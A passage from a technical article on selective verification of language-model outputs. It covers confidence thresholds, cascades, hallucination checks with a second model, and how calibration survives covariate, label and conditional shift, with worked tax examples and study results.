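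Results from one study favour asking a model for a plain probability and accounting for the severity of errors afterwards, rather than telling the model about severity and letting it adjust. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) tested this with four language models reviewing code. Each model gave one set of probabilities when told that both kinds of error were equally bad, and another when told that one kind was ten times as bad as the other. For all four, using the threshold for the unequal case on the second set gave a larger loss than using it on the first. Even the first set was not very useful, since at most 2.25% of the candidates were approved, and the reviewer that approved none had the lowest loss.

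### A fixed threshold or a fixed budget

Many firms start from the number of checks they can make. If all errors are equally harmful and all checks are equally effective, a firm that can make 1,000 checks does best by checking the 1,000 answers most likely to be wrong. To do this, it only needs to rank the answers correctly by how likely they are to be wrong.

A budget rule doesn't show whether the budget is large enough. In the opening example of 10,000 tax answers, 1,400 errors remained among the 9,000 unchecked answers. At a loss of 20 per error, the average loss was about 3.1 per unchecked answer, so checking all 9,000 would have been worthwhile. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* combines the two approaches. It chooses the threshold with the lowest total cost among those that keep the number of reviews within capacity and the rate of critical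 errors within set limits. If no threshold meets these conditions, the paper treats the system as unfit to run without full review.

Ranking by score is also not enough when some errors do more harm than others. Even a budget rule then needs calibrated scores, because it has to compare expected losses. Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of being right and an error in it would cause a loss of 30, while another has a 60% chance and an error would cause a loss of 10. The expected losses are 3 and 4, so the second answer should be verified first. If the checker reports 0.85 and 0.6, the scores are in the right order, but the expected losses appear to be 4.5 and 4, so the first answer would be verified first.

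Errors also differ in how easily a reviewer can fix them. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) rank answers by review value, which is the estimated risk of error multiplied by how fixable and how serious the likely error is, divided by the cost of review. They built a test set of 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half with deliberate errors, and allowed 144 reviews. Ranking by risk alone and ranking by review value caught almost the same number of wrong answers, close to the maximum of 144. But a reviewer could correct about 102 of the errors caught by review value directly from the evidence, compared with 43 of those caught by risk alone.

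Despite this gain, the second ranking left more serious errors behind. It led to no review of answers that overstated the scope of a claim, because the benchmark rated these as hard to fix. Park and colleagues set the fixability values for each type of error themselves, so the experiment shows what such a ranking could achieve if a firm had good estimates.

### Two pools with different miscalibration

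The budget rule fails badly when a checker is miscalibrated in different ways for different groups of answers. Suppose pool A contains 1,000 answers scored 0.8, of which 90% are right, and pool B contains 1,000 answers scored 0.9, of which 60% are right. The pools might cover different topics or come from different generators. With 1,000 checks, the accountant starts from the lowest scores and checks all of pool A, which catches 100 wrong answers and misses the 400 in pool B.

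| Which answers the accountant checks | Errors found | Errors left | Loss from errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest scores first (pool A) | 100 | 400 | 8,000 |
| 1,000 at random | about 250 | about 250 | about 5,000 |
| Pool B | 400 | 100 | 2,000 |

Using the scores to choose which outputs to verify is worse than choosing them at random. AUROC for the combined pools is 0.30, compared with 0.5 for random scores. The checker is underconfident by 0.1 on pool A and overconfident by 0.3 on pool B, which is enough to reverse the pools' order. If it distorted the scores in both pools by the same increasing function, the order would stay the same, however large the distortion.

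A threshold can fail here too, depending on where it lies. At 0.95, the firm rightly checks both pools, because a check costs 1 and the expected losses are 2 and 8 per answer. If a check cost 3, the threshold would be 0.85. The firm would then check pool A, where each check saves only 2, and accept pool B at an expected loss of 8 per answer.

Recalibrating the combined pools doesn't solve the problem if the correction has to preserve order. The best such correction gives every answer a score of 0.75, the overall accuracy. This reduces calibration error to zero, but the accountant is back to choosing answers at random. Dey and colleagues call the loss from merging scores in this way the pooling gap. The firm can avoid it by correcting each pool separately, replacing 0.8 with 0.9 in pool A and 0.9 with 0.6 in pool B. To do so, it must know which pool an answer belongs to and have some verified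 answers from each.

### Checking only the uncertain middle

A system that can discard an answer and generate another can accept, reject or verify each one. If discarding a correct answer costs 5, rejecting without a check has an expected cost of 5p, which is less than the cost of a check when p is below 0.2. With the earlier costs, the system should reject below 0.2, accept above 0.95 and verify in between. Kiyani and colleagues prove that, with calibrated scores, some policy with two such thresholds is always optimal.

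Another version adjusts both thresholds as check results come in. On small Sudoku puzzles, where a language model proposes one digit at a time, checking every proposal solved 44.2% of the puzzles with 5.32 checks per puzzle. Checking selectively solved 43.1% with 2.87 checks, and using the score alone solved 33.6%. On the hardest math problems, where the scores were less decisive, the savings were smaller. Two checks per problem gave 60% accuracy, compared with 63.5% for 2.8 checks.

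In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) use a similar band to decide when to consult a second language model about a possible hallucination (a plausible but false answer). Their method has four steps.

1. The generator answers the question ten more times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary.
2. A small language model compares every pair of answers and estimates, from 0 to 1, how far one implies the other. One minus the average is the inconsistency score, so answers that all agree score near 0.
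3. If the score is below a lower threshold, the system accepts the original answer. If it is above an upper threshold, the system flags the answer as a hallucination.
4. If the score is in between, a second language model answers the same question ten times. The system compares the two models' answers in the same way and flags the original if they disagree too much.

The farther apart the two thresholds are, the more questions go to the second model and the more computation the method uses. The second model helps because the generator's own samples contain limited information. Xue and colleagues trained a neural network on pairwise comparisons of those samples to estimate the best that any method could do with them, and the best existing methods were already close to that limit. Adding comparisons with a second model raised the limit, even when the second model was weaker than the generator.

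The tests covered 20 pairings of five open models on three sets of factual questions, TriviaQA, SQuAD and Natural Questions. Consulting Llama 3 70B as the second model raised AUROC by up to about 0.10 on TriviaQA and SQuAD and 0.07 on Natural Questions. The table gives the share of questions that had to go to the second model to get most of that gain.

| Share of the maximum gain | SQuAD | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
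|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 48.5% | 43.0% | 39.5% |
| 80% | 62.5% | 53.0% | 52.0% |
| 95% | 86.5% | 78.5% | 72.0% |

Xue and colleagues summarise this as up to 28% less computation for 95% of the maximum gain. The 28% is the reduction in calls to the second model on Natural Questions; on SQuAD it was 13.5%. The first 70% of the gain takes fairly few calls, but a user who wants nearly all of it must send most questions to the second model. When the second model was weaker than the generator, detection was best at an intermediate number of calls. This fits the formula for imperfect checks, in which a check that catches few errors and raises many false alarms is worth using only on doubtful answers.

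The band misses errors that the generator repeats in every sample, as agreement-based scores usually do. Such errors score close to 0, so the system accepts them without consulting the second model. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that these errors do not become rarer as models grow, unlike errors that vary between samples, and that all four types of detection method it tested had trouble with them. It also found that the errors often differ between models, and that information from a second model's internal states made them much easier to detect. The system therefore skips the second model on a group of errors where it could be especially useful.

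The cost rule would treat these answers differently. Suppose 600 of 1,000 answers show near-total agreement and 10% of them are wrong. Each has an expected loss of 2, so a check costing 1 pays if it catches more than half of the errors and raises no false alarms. In that case no level of agreement is high enough to skip the check, and the band should have no upper cut-off for agreement at all. (How often a second model makes the same mistake as the first is a separate question.)

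### Cascades

In a cascade, the step that takes the most compute is running a larger model. The simplest design, which *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) sets out formally, runs models in a fixed order and stops at the first one whose confidence exceeds its threshold. This design needs no extra training and often performs about as well as more complicated methods. But a larger model won't necessarily do better when a small one has low confidence, and running it wastes compute if the question is too hard for both.

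Hao and colleagues therefore estimate how much the large model would improve on the small one. They calibrate both models on labelled questions, sort the questions by the small model's confidence and divide them into bins of equal size. In each bin, they subtract the small model's average confidence from the large model's. The small model answers each new question first. If its confidence falls in a bin where the difference is small, the system keeps that answer. Otherwise, it runs the large model.

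The cascade's score is the share of the accuracy gap between its small and large models that it recovered, averaged over all possible budgets. Choosing at random which questions to send to the large model would give 0.5. With Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, the cascade scored about 0.70 on the MMLU exam, 0.75 on grade-school math and between 0.66 and 0.69 on short programming tasks, depending on the calibration method. Calibrated confidence did better than raw confidence on all five language datasets. On ImageNet photographs, calibration made little difference because the small model was already well calibrated.

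The method also lost much of its advantage when the images were heavily degraded. The score fell from 0.80 on the original photographs to 0.64 with random noise, 0.60 with motion blur and 0.54 with fog, the last barely better than choosing at random.

### Checking a chain of reasoning step by step

*ConfSpec* (Liu and He, 2026) applies a confidence threshold within a single answer. Large reasoning models are slow because they write thousands of words before answering. To save time, a small model drafts the next five steps, and the large model writes its own version of each step in parallel. The small model judges whether the two versions of each step are equivalent, and its probability for that verdict is the confidence score. If the score is at least 0.9, the system follows the verdict; otherwise, the large model makes the judgment. The system keeps the drafted steps up to the first rejection.

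Liu and He tested this on three sets of math problems, a science exam and a set of programming tasks. The table shows average results for one model family, with a small model of 1.5 billion parameters and a large one of 32 billion. The large model alone was 82.0% accurate.

| Who judges whether the steps match | Accuracy | Speed relative to the large model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Always the small model | 60.9% | 2.17× |
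| Small model if its confidence is at least 0.8 | 72.6% | 1.83× |
| Small model if its confidence is at least 0.9 | 81.5% | 1.68× |
| Small model if its confidence is at least 0.95 | 81.7% | 1.56× |
| Always the large model | 81.8% | 1.42× |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 reduces accuracy by nine points for a small gain in speed. On AIME, a set of competition problems, accuracy falls from 69% to 49%. A developer would lose a lot of accuracy if they set the threshold slightly too low or if their small model became slightly more confident.

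Liu and He's own figures suggest that the small models are not well calibrated for this task, although the paper describes them that way. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model had a confidence of at least 0.9, its verdict matched the large model's only 81% of the time. For a small model from another family, the figure was 87%. With calibrated scores, both figures would be at least 90%. The 0.9 threshold performed well in tests, but a developer couldn't have derived it by reading the scores as probabilities. The final answers probably hold up despite so many wrong verdicts because some of those verdicts only reject a good step, which wastes time, and because the large model can sometimes recover from a bad step later.

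### A verdict instead of a number

*Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) uses an exchange between two language models, rather than a numerical score, to decide which answers to trust. One model, the prover, answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five separate claims. The second model accepts the argument, rejects it or challenges the weakest claim. After a challenge, the prover defends the claim or changes its answer, and the exchange continues for up to twelve turns. An answer counts as trusted if the second model accepts it and the prover never changed it.

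With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as its challenger, the system trusted 77% of the answers on GPQA Diamond, the set of graduate-level science questions. Of these, 84.2% were right, compared with 52.2% of the rest. A stricter version, in which Haiku had to raise at least one challenge, trusted 65% of the answers, and 89.9% of those were right. Asking Sonnet each question eight times and trusting only unanimous answers did better than the stricter version, trusting 72% of the answers, of which 91.5% were right. This took eight model calls per question, while the basic version of the system took about three and the stricter version about six.

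The two methods make different mistakes. Sonnet's samples all agreed on a wrong answer for twelve questions, and the stricter form of deliberation classified eight of those answers as untrusted. Deliberation can catch some repeated errors that agreement between samples misses. On the 107 questions where both methods classified the answer as trusted, 96.3% of the answers were right.

A verdict has no threshold to adjust when costs change, so a firm has to measure the accuracy of the trusted answers and apply the cost rule to them as a group. If each error loses 20 and 84.2% of the trusted answers are right, the expected loss is about 3.2 per answer, and the firm should check the trusted answers too. With GPT-5.4 as the prover and a smaller version as its challenger, the system trusted only 43% of the answers, but 97.6% of those were right. The expected loss is then about 0.5 per answer, low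 enough to skip the check. However, the 97.6% is based on two errors in about 85 trusted answers, and a true error rate of 5% would produce two or fewer errors about one time in five.

The measured accuracy also applies only to similar questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of expert questions, only 15.2% of the trusted answers from the pairing of Sonnet and Haiku were right, compared with about 22% of the others. A firm that checked only the untrusted answers would have found fewer errors than if it had checked the same number at random. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it could not evaluate. With GPT-5.5 as the prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the challenger, 59.0% of the trusted answers were right, compared with 31.0% of the rest.

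## Why calibration depends on the distribution

The second premise of selective verification is that a score means the same on future inputs as it did where someone measured it. The definition of calibration gives no such assurance. Statisticians write the share of correct outputs at score s as E[Y | S = s], where Y is the correctness label and S the score. Calibration requires this share to equal s, but the share is an average over many different inputs:

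E[Y | S = s] = Σ Pr(x | S = s) × Pr(correct | x), summed over all inputs x.

Here x is everything the checker sees, including the question, the answer and any reference material. The first factor is the mix of inputs at that score, and the second is the chance of a correct answer for each input. If either changes, the average can move. Afrin and Shihab therefore describe calibration as local to a distribution. The *source* is the setting where someone measured or corrected the scores, and the *target* is the setting where they use them.

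### Covariate shift

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the chance of a correct answer for each input does not. In the earlier tax example, answers about payroll tax were right 95% of the time and answers about inheritance tax 65% of the time. With equal numbers of each, a score of 0.8 for every answer was perfectly calibrated.

Now suppose the firm takes on more estate work, and only 10% of the questions concern payroll. Accuracy at a score of 0.8 becomes 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.68, even though the generator is as good at each type of question as before. Out of 1,000 answers with that score, 320 are wrong, while the score implies 200.

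This can make a threshold wrong. If an undetected error costs 20 and a check costs 5, the threshold is 0.75, so the firm accepts all these answers. That was sensible under the old mix, when accepting an answer had an expected loss of 4. Under the new mix the expected loss is 6.4, so the firm should check them all.

The confidence score already had this weakness on the source data, but no calibration test there could detect it. Dey and colleagues split the Brier score into noise in the outcomes, information missing from the confidence score, and calibration error. In the example, every answer's confidence score is 0.15 away from the true probability for its type, a squared distance of 0.0225. With equal numbers of each type, all of this is missing information, and the calibration error is zero. With the 10:90 mix, 0.0144 of it is calibration error and 0.0081 is missing information.

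Researchers call the hidden part *grouping loss*. *Beyond calibration* (2022) introduced a way to estimate it and found it in pretrained vision and language networks, notably under distribution shift. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) found substantial grouping loss in language models' confidence, for example between questions about well-known and obscure subjects.

Measured data show a pattern similar to the tax example. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) examined a model's answers to exam questions on computer security. Among answers with confidence between 70% and 80%, average confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%, so the model seemed well calibrated. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the model's written reasoning included several plausible answers, and 90.6% for the other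 53 answers. The figures imply that the less accurate group had about 34 answers, so its accuracy is uncertain by many percentage points, though chance alone is unlikely to explain a 40-point gap. If nine in ten answers had come from that group, accuracy at the same confidence would have been about 54%.

A change in the mix of questions can also stop the scores from ranking answers by reliability. Suppose the firm also gets questions on sales tax, and the answers always have a score of 0.7 and an accuracy of 70%. Answers with a score of 0.8 were more reliable than these under the old mix, but only 68% of them are correct under the new one. An accountant who checks the lowest scores first would therefore start with the sales tax answers, even though they are now slightly more reliable.

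Some changes in the mix of inputs do not affect calibration. If every score equalled the true probability that the output for that input is correct, calibration would hold under any covariate shift. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022) note in *Calibrated Selective Classification* that a shift in inputs is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in accuracy. A firm that monitors only whether its questions look different will therefore get some false alarms and miss some real problems.

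Accepting only some outputs can also change calibration. If acceptance depends only on the score, the accepted answers at 0.8 are the same mix as before, so calibration at that score stays the same. If the firm also sends every inheritance question to review, the accepted answers at 0.8 are all about payroll, and 95% of them are right. Fisch and colleagues use this effect by training a second network to accept the inputs on which the first network's confidence is reliable. On image classification and lung-cancer risk, this cut calibration error among accepted cases by 18–25%, averaged over different acceptance rates, compared with simpler rules such as accepting the most confident predictions.

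### Label shift

In label shift, the share of correct outputs changes, but the scores of correct outputs keep the same distribution, and so do the scores of incorrect ones. The generator makes more mistakes, but they look like the old mistakes. Bayes' rule gives the odds that an answer with score s is correct:

odds(correct | s) = π / (1 − π) × f₁(s) / f₀(s).

Here π is the overall accuracy, and f₁(s) and f₀(s) are the frequencies of score s among correct and incorrect answers. Under label shift, f₁(s) / f₀(s) is the same in source and target. Dividing the target's equation by the source's cancels it:

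target odds = source odds × [π_t / (1 − π_t)] / [π_s / (1 − π_s)].

Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 40%. The overall odds of a correct answer fall from 4 to 2/3, so the odds for every answer are divided by six. A calibrated score of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9, which fall to 1.5, or a probability of 0.6. By the same formula, 0.99 becomes 0.94 and 0.5 becomes 0.14. A firm whose costs require a threshold of 0.95 would have to raise it to about 0.991 on the original scores.

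AUROC measures how well the confidence scores rank correct outputs above incorrect ones. The distribution of scores within each group has not changed, so AUROC stays exactly the same even as the scores become badly wrong as probabilities.

Temperature scaling cannot make this correction. For a single correctness score, it divides the log-odds by a constant, so 0.5 stays at 0.5. Platt scaling can, because it also adds an offset, which here should be −ln 6, or about −1.8.

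The formula requires the target accuracy, which a firm can estimate without verifying any new answers if label shift holds. Suppose that in the source, correct answers have an average score of 0.85 and incorrect ones 0.60. If 40% of the target answers are correct, the target's average score will be 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.70. A firm that observes an average of 0.70 can therefore solve for the accuracy. The average score has dropped only from 0.80 to 0.70, although accuracy has halved. Afrin and Shihab use a more refined procedure, which starts from the source accuracy, corrects every target score, takes the average of the corrected scores as the new estimate of accuracy, and repeats until the estimate settles.

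The assumption is strong, because harder questions tend to lower the scores of correct answers too. Suppose harder questions lower the average score to 0.70, and accuracy is also 70%. The backward calculation still gives 40%, so the correction distorts scores that may have been well calibrated. When Afrin and Shihab tried their procedure on real changes of task, it made the scores slightly worse on average.

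### Conditional shift

In conditional shift, the chance of a correct answer changes even when the input stays the same. If a legislature changes the inheritance-tax allowance, for example, an answer that was right in March can be wrong in April. Replacing the generator can have a similar effect on a checker that sees only the question, because the new model may have a different chance of answering that question correctly.

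Neither the scores nor the overall accuracy need show any sign of it. Afrin and Shihab prove this with a source in which half the answers have a score of 1/4 and half a score of 3/4, and both scores are calibrated, so overall accuracy is 1/2. They then compare two targets:

- In target A nothing has changed, and the calibration error is 0.
- In target B, answers with a score of 1/4 are right 3/4 of the time, and answers with a score of 3/4 are right 1/4 of the time. The calibration error is 1/2.

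Both targets have the same distribution of scores as the source and the same accuracy. AUROC differs, at 0.75 in A and 0.25 in B, but calculating it requires correctness labels from the target.

A second construction shows that no method can guarantee calibration using only labelled source data and unlabelled target data. Suppose there are two possible targets, and every output in both has the same input and the same score. An output is correct with probability 1/4 in the first target and 3/4 in the second. A correction method receives identical data in both cases, so it must return the same number q. Its error is |q − 1/4| in the first case and |q − 3/4| in the second. These errors add up to at least 1/2, so at least one is 1/4 or more. Choosing q = 1/2 minimizes the larger error, which is then 1/4 in both cases.

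Neither more unlabelled data nor a better algorithm would help. Dey and colleagues prove a similar bound for a firm that also has a second predictor of correctness, fixed in advance. Suppose accuracy at some score could be either √δ higher or √δ lower, and the data would look the same in both cases. Then any correction of the score has a squared error at least δ above the best possible in at least one of the two cases. In Afrin and Shihab's construction, √δ is 1/4.

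A method can still succeed without target labels if we assume some limit on how correctness can change. Covariate shift and label shift are both assumptions of this kind. Collecting target labels also works, and this extreme example requires very few. An accountant who verified eleven target answers and chose the case that most of them supported would be right about 97% of the time.

### Reweighting the source data

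Under covariate shift, a firm can calculate the Brier score or log loss in the target from labelled source data alone, provided it knows how the mix has changed. Let P_s(x) and P_t(x) be the probabilities of input x in source and target, and let w(x) = P_t(x) / P_s(x) be their ratio. Write ℓ for the penalty on a single output, after any calibration map. Then

E_t[ℓ] = Σ P_t(x) × E[ℓ | x]

= Σ P_s(x) × w(x) × E[ℓ | x]

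= E_s[w(X) × ℓ].

The first line assumes covariate shift, because it uses the same average penalty for input x in both settings. The second line replaces P_t(x) with P_s(x) × w(x), and the third is the definition of a weighted average over the source. Since the identity holds for every calibration map, the map with the lowest weighted loss on the source also has the lowest loss on the target. Weighting the source loss in this way is called importance weighting.

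In the tax example, payroll falls from 50% to 10% of questions, so its weight is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. Inheritance rises from 50% to 90%, so its weight is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. Of 1,000 verified source answers, 475 on payroll and 325 on inheritance are correct. Their weighted total is 475 × 0.2 + 325 × 1.8 = 680, and dividing by 1,000 gives the target accuracy of 0.68. The weighted Brier score of the old confidence, 0.8, is 0.232, the same score the firm would measure in the target. The best replacement for 0.8 is 0.68.

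The calculation has three requirements.

- Source and target must overlap: every kind of input that occurs in the target must also occur in the source. If the target includes questions on cryptocurrency and the source has none, no weight can make up for the missing labels.
- The firm must know the ratios. In practice, analysts often train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs and convert its probabilities into weights. With equal samples from each, a probability of 0.90 that an input comes from the target gives a weight of 9, and a probability of 0.99 gives a weight of 99, so small errors in the classifier can matter a great deal.
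- The chance of a correct answer must be unchanged for each input, and the checker must still give that input the same score.

Overlap can also be too small to be useful. A common measure is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which estimates how many equally weighted labels would be as informative. In the tax example, 1,000 labels have an effective sample size of about 610. If only 1% of the source questions had been about inheritance, the ten labels on inheritance would each have a weight of 90, and the effective sample size would be about 12.

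Analysts can increase overlap by describing inputs more coarsely. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) tested this on a method that sets thresholds for filtering false claims out of medical answers. The study put easy questions in the source and hard ones in the target, then estimated the weights from only summaries of a self-consistency score and the lengths of the prompt and response. Weighting brought the results for each risk group closer to their intended level. But the study had used a score of the same kind to separate easy questions from hard ones, so the features were well suited to this shift. Coarse features are riskier when the shift is unknown. If payroll and inheritance questions are equally long, weights based on length would leave the 0.8 uncorrected, because accuracy at a given length has changed.

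Poor results from estimated weights therefore don't show which requirement failed. Weighting made almost no difference when Afrin and Shihab applied it to data from real language tasks, which they attribute to a lack of overlap between their representations of the texts.

### Calibration within many groups

Importance weighting takes a new set of weights for every target. A firm can avoid this by giving payroll answers a score of 0.95 and inheritance answers a score of 0.65 in the first place. *Multicalibration* is calibration within every group in a chosen collection, where groups may overlap:

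Pr(correct | score = p, output in group g) = p, for every score p and every group g.

If a checker meets this condition, it stays calibrated in any mixture of the groups, because outputs with score p have accuracy p in every group and averaging across groups leaves that accuracy unchanged. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) motivates the idea with a language model that could be underconfident on questions about state capitals and overconfident on requests for academic citations, yet perfectly calibrated overall.

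The usual algorithm finds the combination of group and score with the largest squared gap between score and accuracy, weighted by its share of outputs. It replaces the score for those outputs with their observed accuracy, then repeats until all the gaps are small. In the tax example, the algorithm makes two corrections, each of which lowers the Brier score by 0.5 × 0.15² = 0.01125. Together they remove the 0.0225 of error hidden in the original confidence score.

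A single calibration map cannot calibrate scores in every group when the same score corresponds to different probabilities in different groups. Correcting the scores then requires knowing which group an output belongs to. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, describe a classifier whose score of 0.9 means an 85% chance of illness in one hospital and 95% in another. Any function of the score alone gives both sets of patients the same number. Wald and colleagues prove that one map can calibrate the scores in every hospital if each score corresponds to the same chance of illness in all of them.

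A firm might also face changes other than new mixtures of known groups. Wald and colleagues prove that a linear classifier with normally distributed features will be calibrated in a new hospital if it is calibrated in enough sufficiently varied hospitals. There must be more than twice as many hospitals as unstable features, such as marks that technicians put on X-rays. The proof assumes unlimited data, and they regard it more as motivation for their experiments than as a justification.

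Those experiments give indirect support, because the results below measure accuracy and not whether the scores were calibrated in the new places. On satellite images, a correction fitted to the pooled data raised accuracy in the worst unseen region from 32.6% to 33.1%. A correction that minimised the error in the worst training region raised it to 37.2%, and fine-tuning with a penalty for miscalibration in each region raised it to 44.2%. On tissue slides from an unseen hospital, the two corrections did equally well.

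Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, prove a result for targets not specified in advance. An analyst chooses a collection of weight functions w, each describing a possible covariate shift, and adjusts the predictions p(x) on source data until E_s[w(X) × (Y − p(X))] is close to zero for every w. By the weighting identity, when w matches the target's shift, this quantity is the target's accuracy minus its average prediction. Averaging the predictions over unlabelled target inputs therefore gives a good estimate of the target's accuracy. The error bound includes a term for the distance between the true shift and the closest one in the collection.

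This would let a firm estimate the total number of errors in a new batch, but it does not make each score reliable, because scores of 0.9 could be too high while scores of 0.5 are too low. Keeping every score calibrated requires a stronger condition: the weighted errors must average zero at each score separately. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) explains that if the collection includes the true ratio w, a score that meets this condition in the source is also calibrated in the target. *HappyMap* (2023) extends the approach to prediction and uncertainty estimates, and *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) gives conditions under which multicalibration itself carries over. Both assume covariate shift.

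Kim and colleagues tested their multicalibrated model by using one US health survey to predict the 15-year death rate in another. The rate was 27.7% in the first survey and 17.6% in the second. The model's prediction was off by 0.5 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for a standard machine-learning model and 2.4 for importance weighting. It was less accurate for some subgroups, such as people aged 18 to 24, for whom it was off by 1.8 points when the true rate was only 2.2%.

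The choice of groups clearly mattered in a second test, on voting rates with artificially strong shifts. When Kim and colleagues used decision trees to search for miscalibrated groups, the error stayed low if the shift followed a decision tree but was considerable if it followed a logistic formula. Grouping questions by tax topic would similarly not help if the firm's new clients asked vaguer questions about the same topics and the generator answered those less accurately.

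Correcting for groups can help even when the groups don't match the topics that change. Fedorova and colleagues had a language model label each answer by features of the written reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim. On four question sets, adding these reasoning groups to topic groups lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0%. Correcting for the reasoning groups alone also improved calibration within topics, although the algorithm never used the topics. This suggests that some errors depend on how the model reasoned and could be similar on new topics. But on one of the four sets, topic groups alone gave a better Brier score than reasoning groups alone.

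A language model may also learn to distinguish between groups of questions during training. The theory in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) predicts that a model will be calibrated on two sets of questions at once if it can easily identify which set a question comes from and estimate the distribution of its answers.

Every group needs its own labels. With 100 verified answers at a score of 0.8, the measured accuracy has a standard error of four percentage points. At that precision, twenty groups with ten score levels each would need 20,000 labels, or fewer if the groups overlap, since one verified answer counts towards every group that contains it. Fedorova and colleagues say the main limitation of all such methods is that they need labelled data that represents the intended use. They warn that a predictor fitted to trivia questions may do badly on politics.

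Conditional shift is harder still to handle. Wu and colleagues extend multicalibration to it by letting the groups depend on the correctness label as well as the input, but they point out that a score meeting all the conditions may not exist. For example, the only function of the original score that is calibrated on both of Afrin and Shihab's targets, A and B, is a constant 1/2, which is useless for choosing what to verify.

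The table covers each shift on its own. Real changes often combine them.

| Shift | Does the ranking survive? | Does calibration survive? | What repairs it | Data the repair needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Not always; scores can change order if they combine inputs of different accuracy | Only if accuracy at each score stays the same under the new mix | Importance weighting | Labelled source outputs, and unlabelled target inputs that overlap with them |
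| Covariate shift that only changes the shares of groups in which the checker is calibrated | Yes, higher scores still mean higher accuracy, though AUROC can change | Yes | No repair needed | Labels from every group beforehand, and the group of each new output |
| Label shift | Yes, and AUROC stays the same | No | The odds correction | Source and target accuracy; labelled source outputs and unlabelled target scores can supply an estimate of the latter |
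| Conditional shift | No guarantee; it can reverse | No guarantee | A new calibration map fitted in the target | Labelled target outputs |

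## Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

When the inputs change, either calibration or ranking can fail without the other. Experiments on confidence scores with no correction fitted afterwards show which of the two still holds.

Ovadia and colleagues (2019) tested image classifiers on increasingly corrupted pictures and found that confidence became less reliable as the corruption grew. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) tested a model trained on SQuAD on a mixture of SQuAD and five other question sets. To keep 80% of its answers correct, the model could answer only 48% of the questions when it used a threshold on its own probabilities, because it was overconfident on the unfamiliar ones. Using a separate model trained to predict errors raised that to 56%. Its training data included some unfamiliar questions, which helped even when they came from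 a different domain than the test questions. For 1,000 such questions, this would leave 440 to check instead of 520.

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested their P(IK) predictor on new tasks. According to *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025), its performance dropped, but it still generalised decently.

### Confidence trained on mathematics

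CALIBER, the training method from Finlay and colleagues, has a model state its confidence twice. Before reasoning, the model estimates its chance of solving the problem, and the reward is higher the closer this estimate is to the share of its attempts that succeed. After answering, it estimates the chance that this particular answer is right, and the reward is higher the closer that estimate is to the correctness label. Both rewards use squared error, as the Brier score does.

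Finlay and colleagues trained models on 30,000 math problems and then tested them on GPQA, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions, and the models got almost all of them wrong. The table compares two versions of the same 30-billion-parameter model, one rewarded only for correct answers and the other trained with CALIBER's rewards as well. The CALIBER figures use the confidence the model stated after its answer.

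| Questions | Accuracy, correctness reward only | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, CALIBER | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, as in training | 83.3% | 0.162 | 0.528 | 81.7% | 0.022 | 0.797 |
| GPQA | 59.9% | 0.400 | 0.503 | 58.0% | 0.025 | 0.731 |
| TriviaQA | 57.4% | 0.418 | 0.509 | 57.0% | 0.111 | 0.857 |
| SimpleQA | 5.1% | 0.942 | 0.506 | 4.9% | 0.399 | 0.673 |

With CALIBER, calibration held up on GPQA, but the ranking got somewhat worse. On TriviaQA the ranking improved, but ECE was five times as high as on math. Calibration was very poor on SimpleQA. If all of the error there is overconfidence, the model's confidence averaged about 45%, while only 5% of its answers were right. A firm that used these scores to estimate the errors in 1,000 such answers would expect about 550 and have about 950. The ranking was still better than chance, so the scores would help somewhat in choosing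 which answers to check.

Ranking can also fail while calibration error stays fairly low. In the 7-billion-parameter version of CALIBER, AUROC fell from 0.806 on math to 0.585 on GPQA, not far above chance, while ECE rose only to 0.093.

A useless confidence score can pass a calibration test. One of the comparison methods asks for confidence only before the model reasons. On math, the 30-billion-parameter model trained this way had an ECE of 0.023, almost as good as CALIBER's, but its AUROC was 0.508, close to chance. On each of the other three sets, its accuracy and ECE add up to about 0.80 (0.614 + 0.190 on GPQA, for example), probably because its confidence averaged about 80% whatever the question. That would look calibrated on math, where the model got 83% of the problems right.

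A developer who chooses between two confidence scores by their calibration on familiar questions can pick the one that does worse on unfamiliar ones. Finlay and colleagues trained a variant of CALIBER with the two targets swapped, so that the confidence before reasoning had to match a single answer's correctness and the confidence afterwards had to match the overall success rate. For the smaller model, this variant had a slightly lower ECE than CALIBER on math (0.024 against 0.028), but a higher one on TriviaQA (0.128 against 0.082) and SimpleQA (0.529 against 0.296).

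### A model grading its own answers

A firm without the means to train a model can ask it whether its answer is true. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself* (Phalod, 2026) tested whether asking is better than using the token probabilities the model has already computed. Five open models with up to 8 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, which contains difficult science questions, and TruthfulQA, which contains questions that many people answer with a common misconception.

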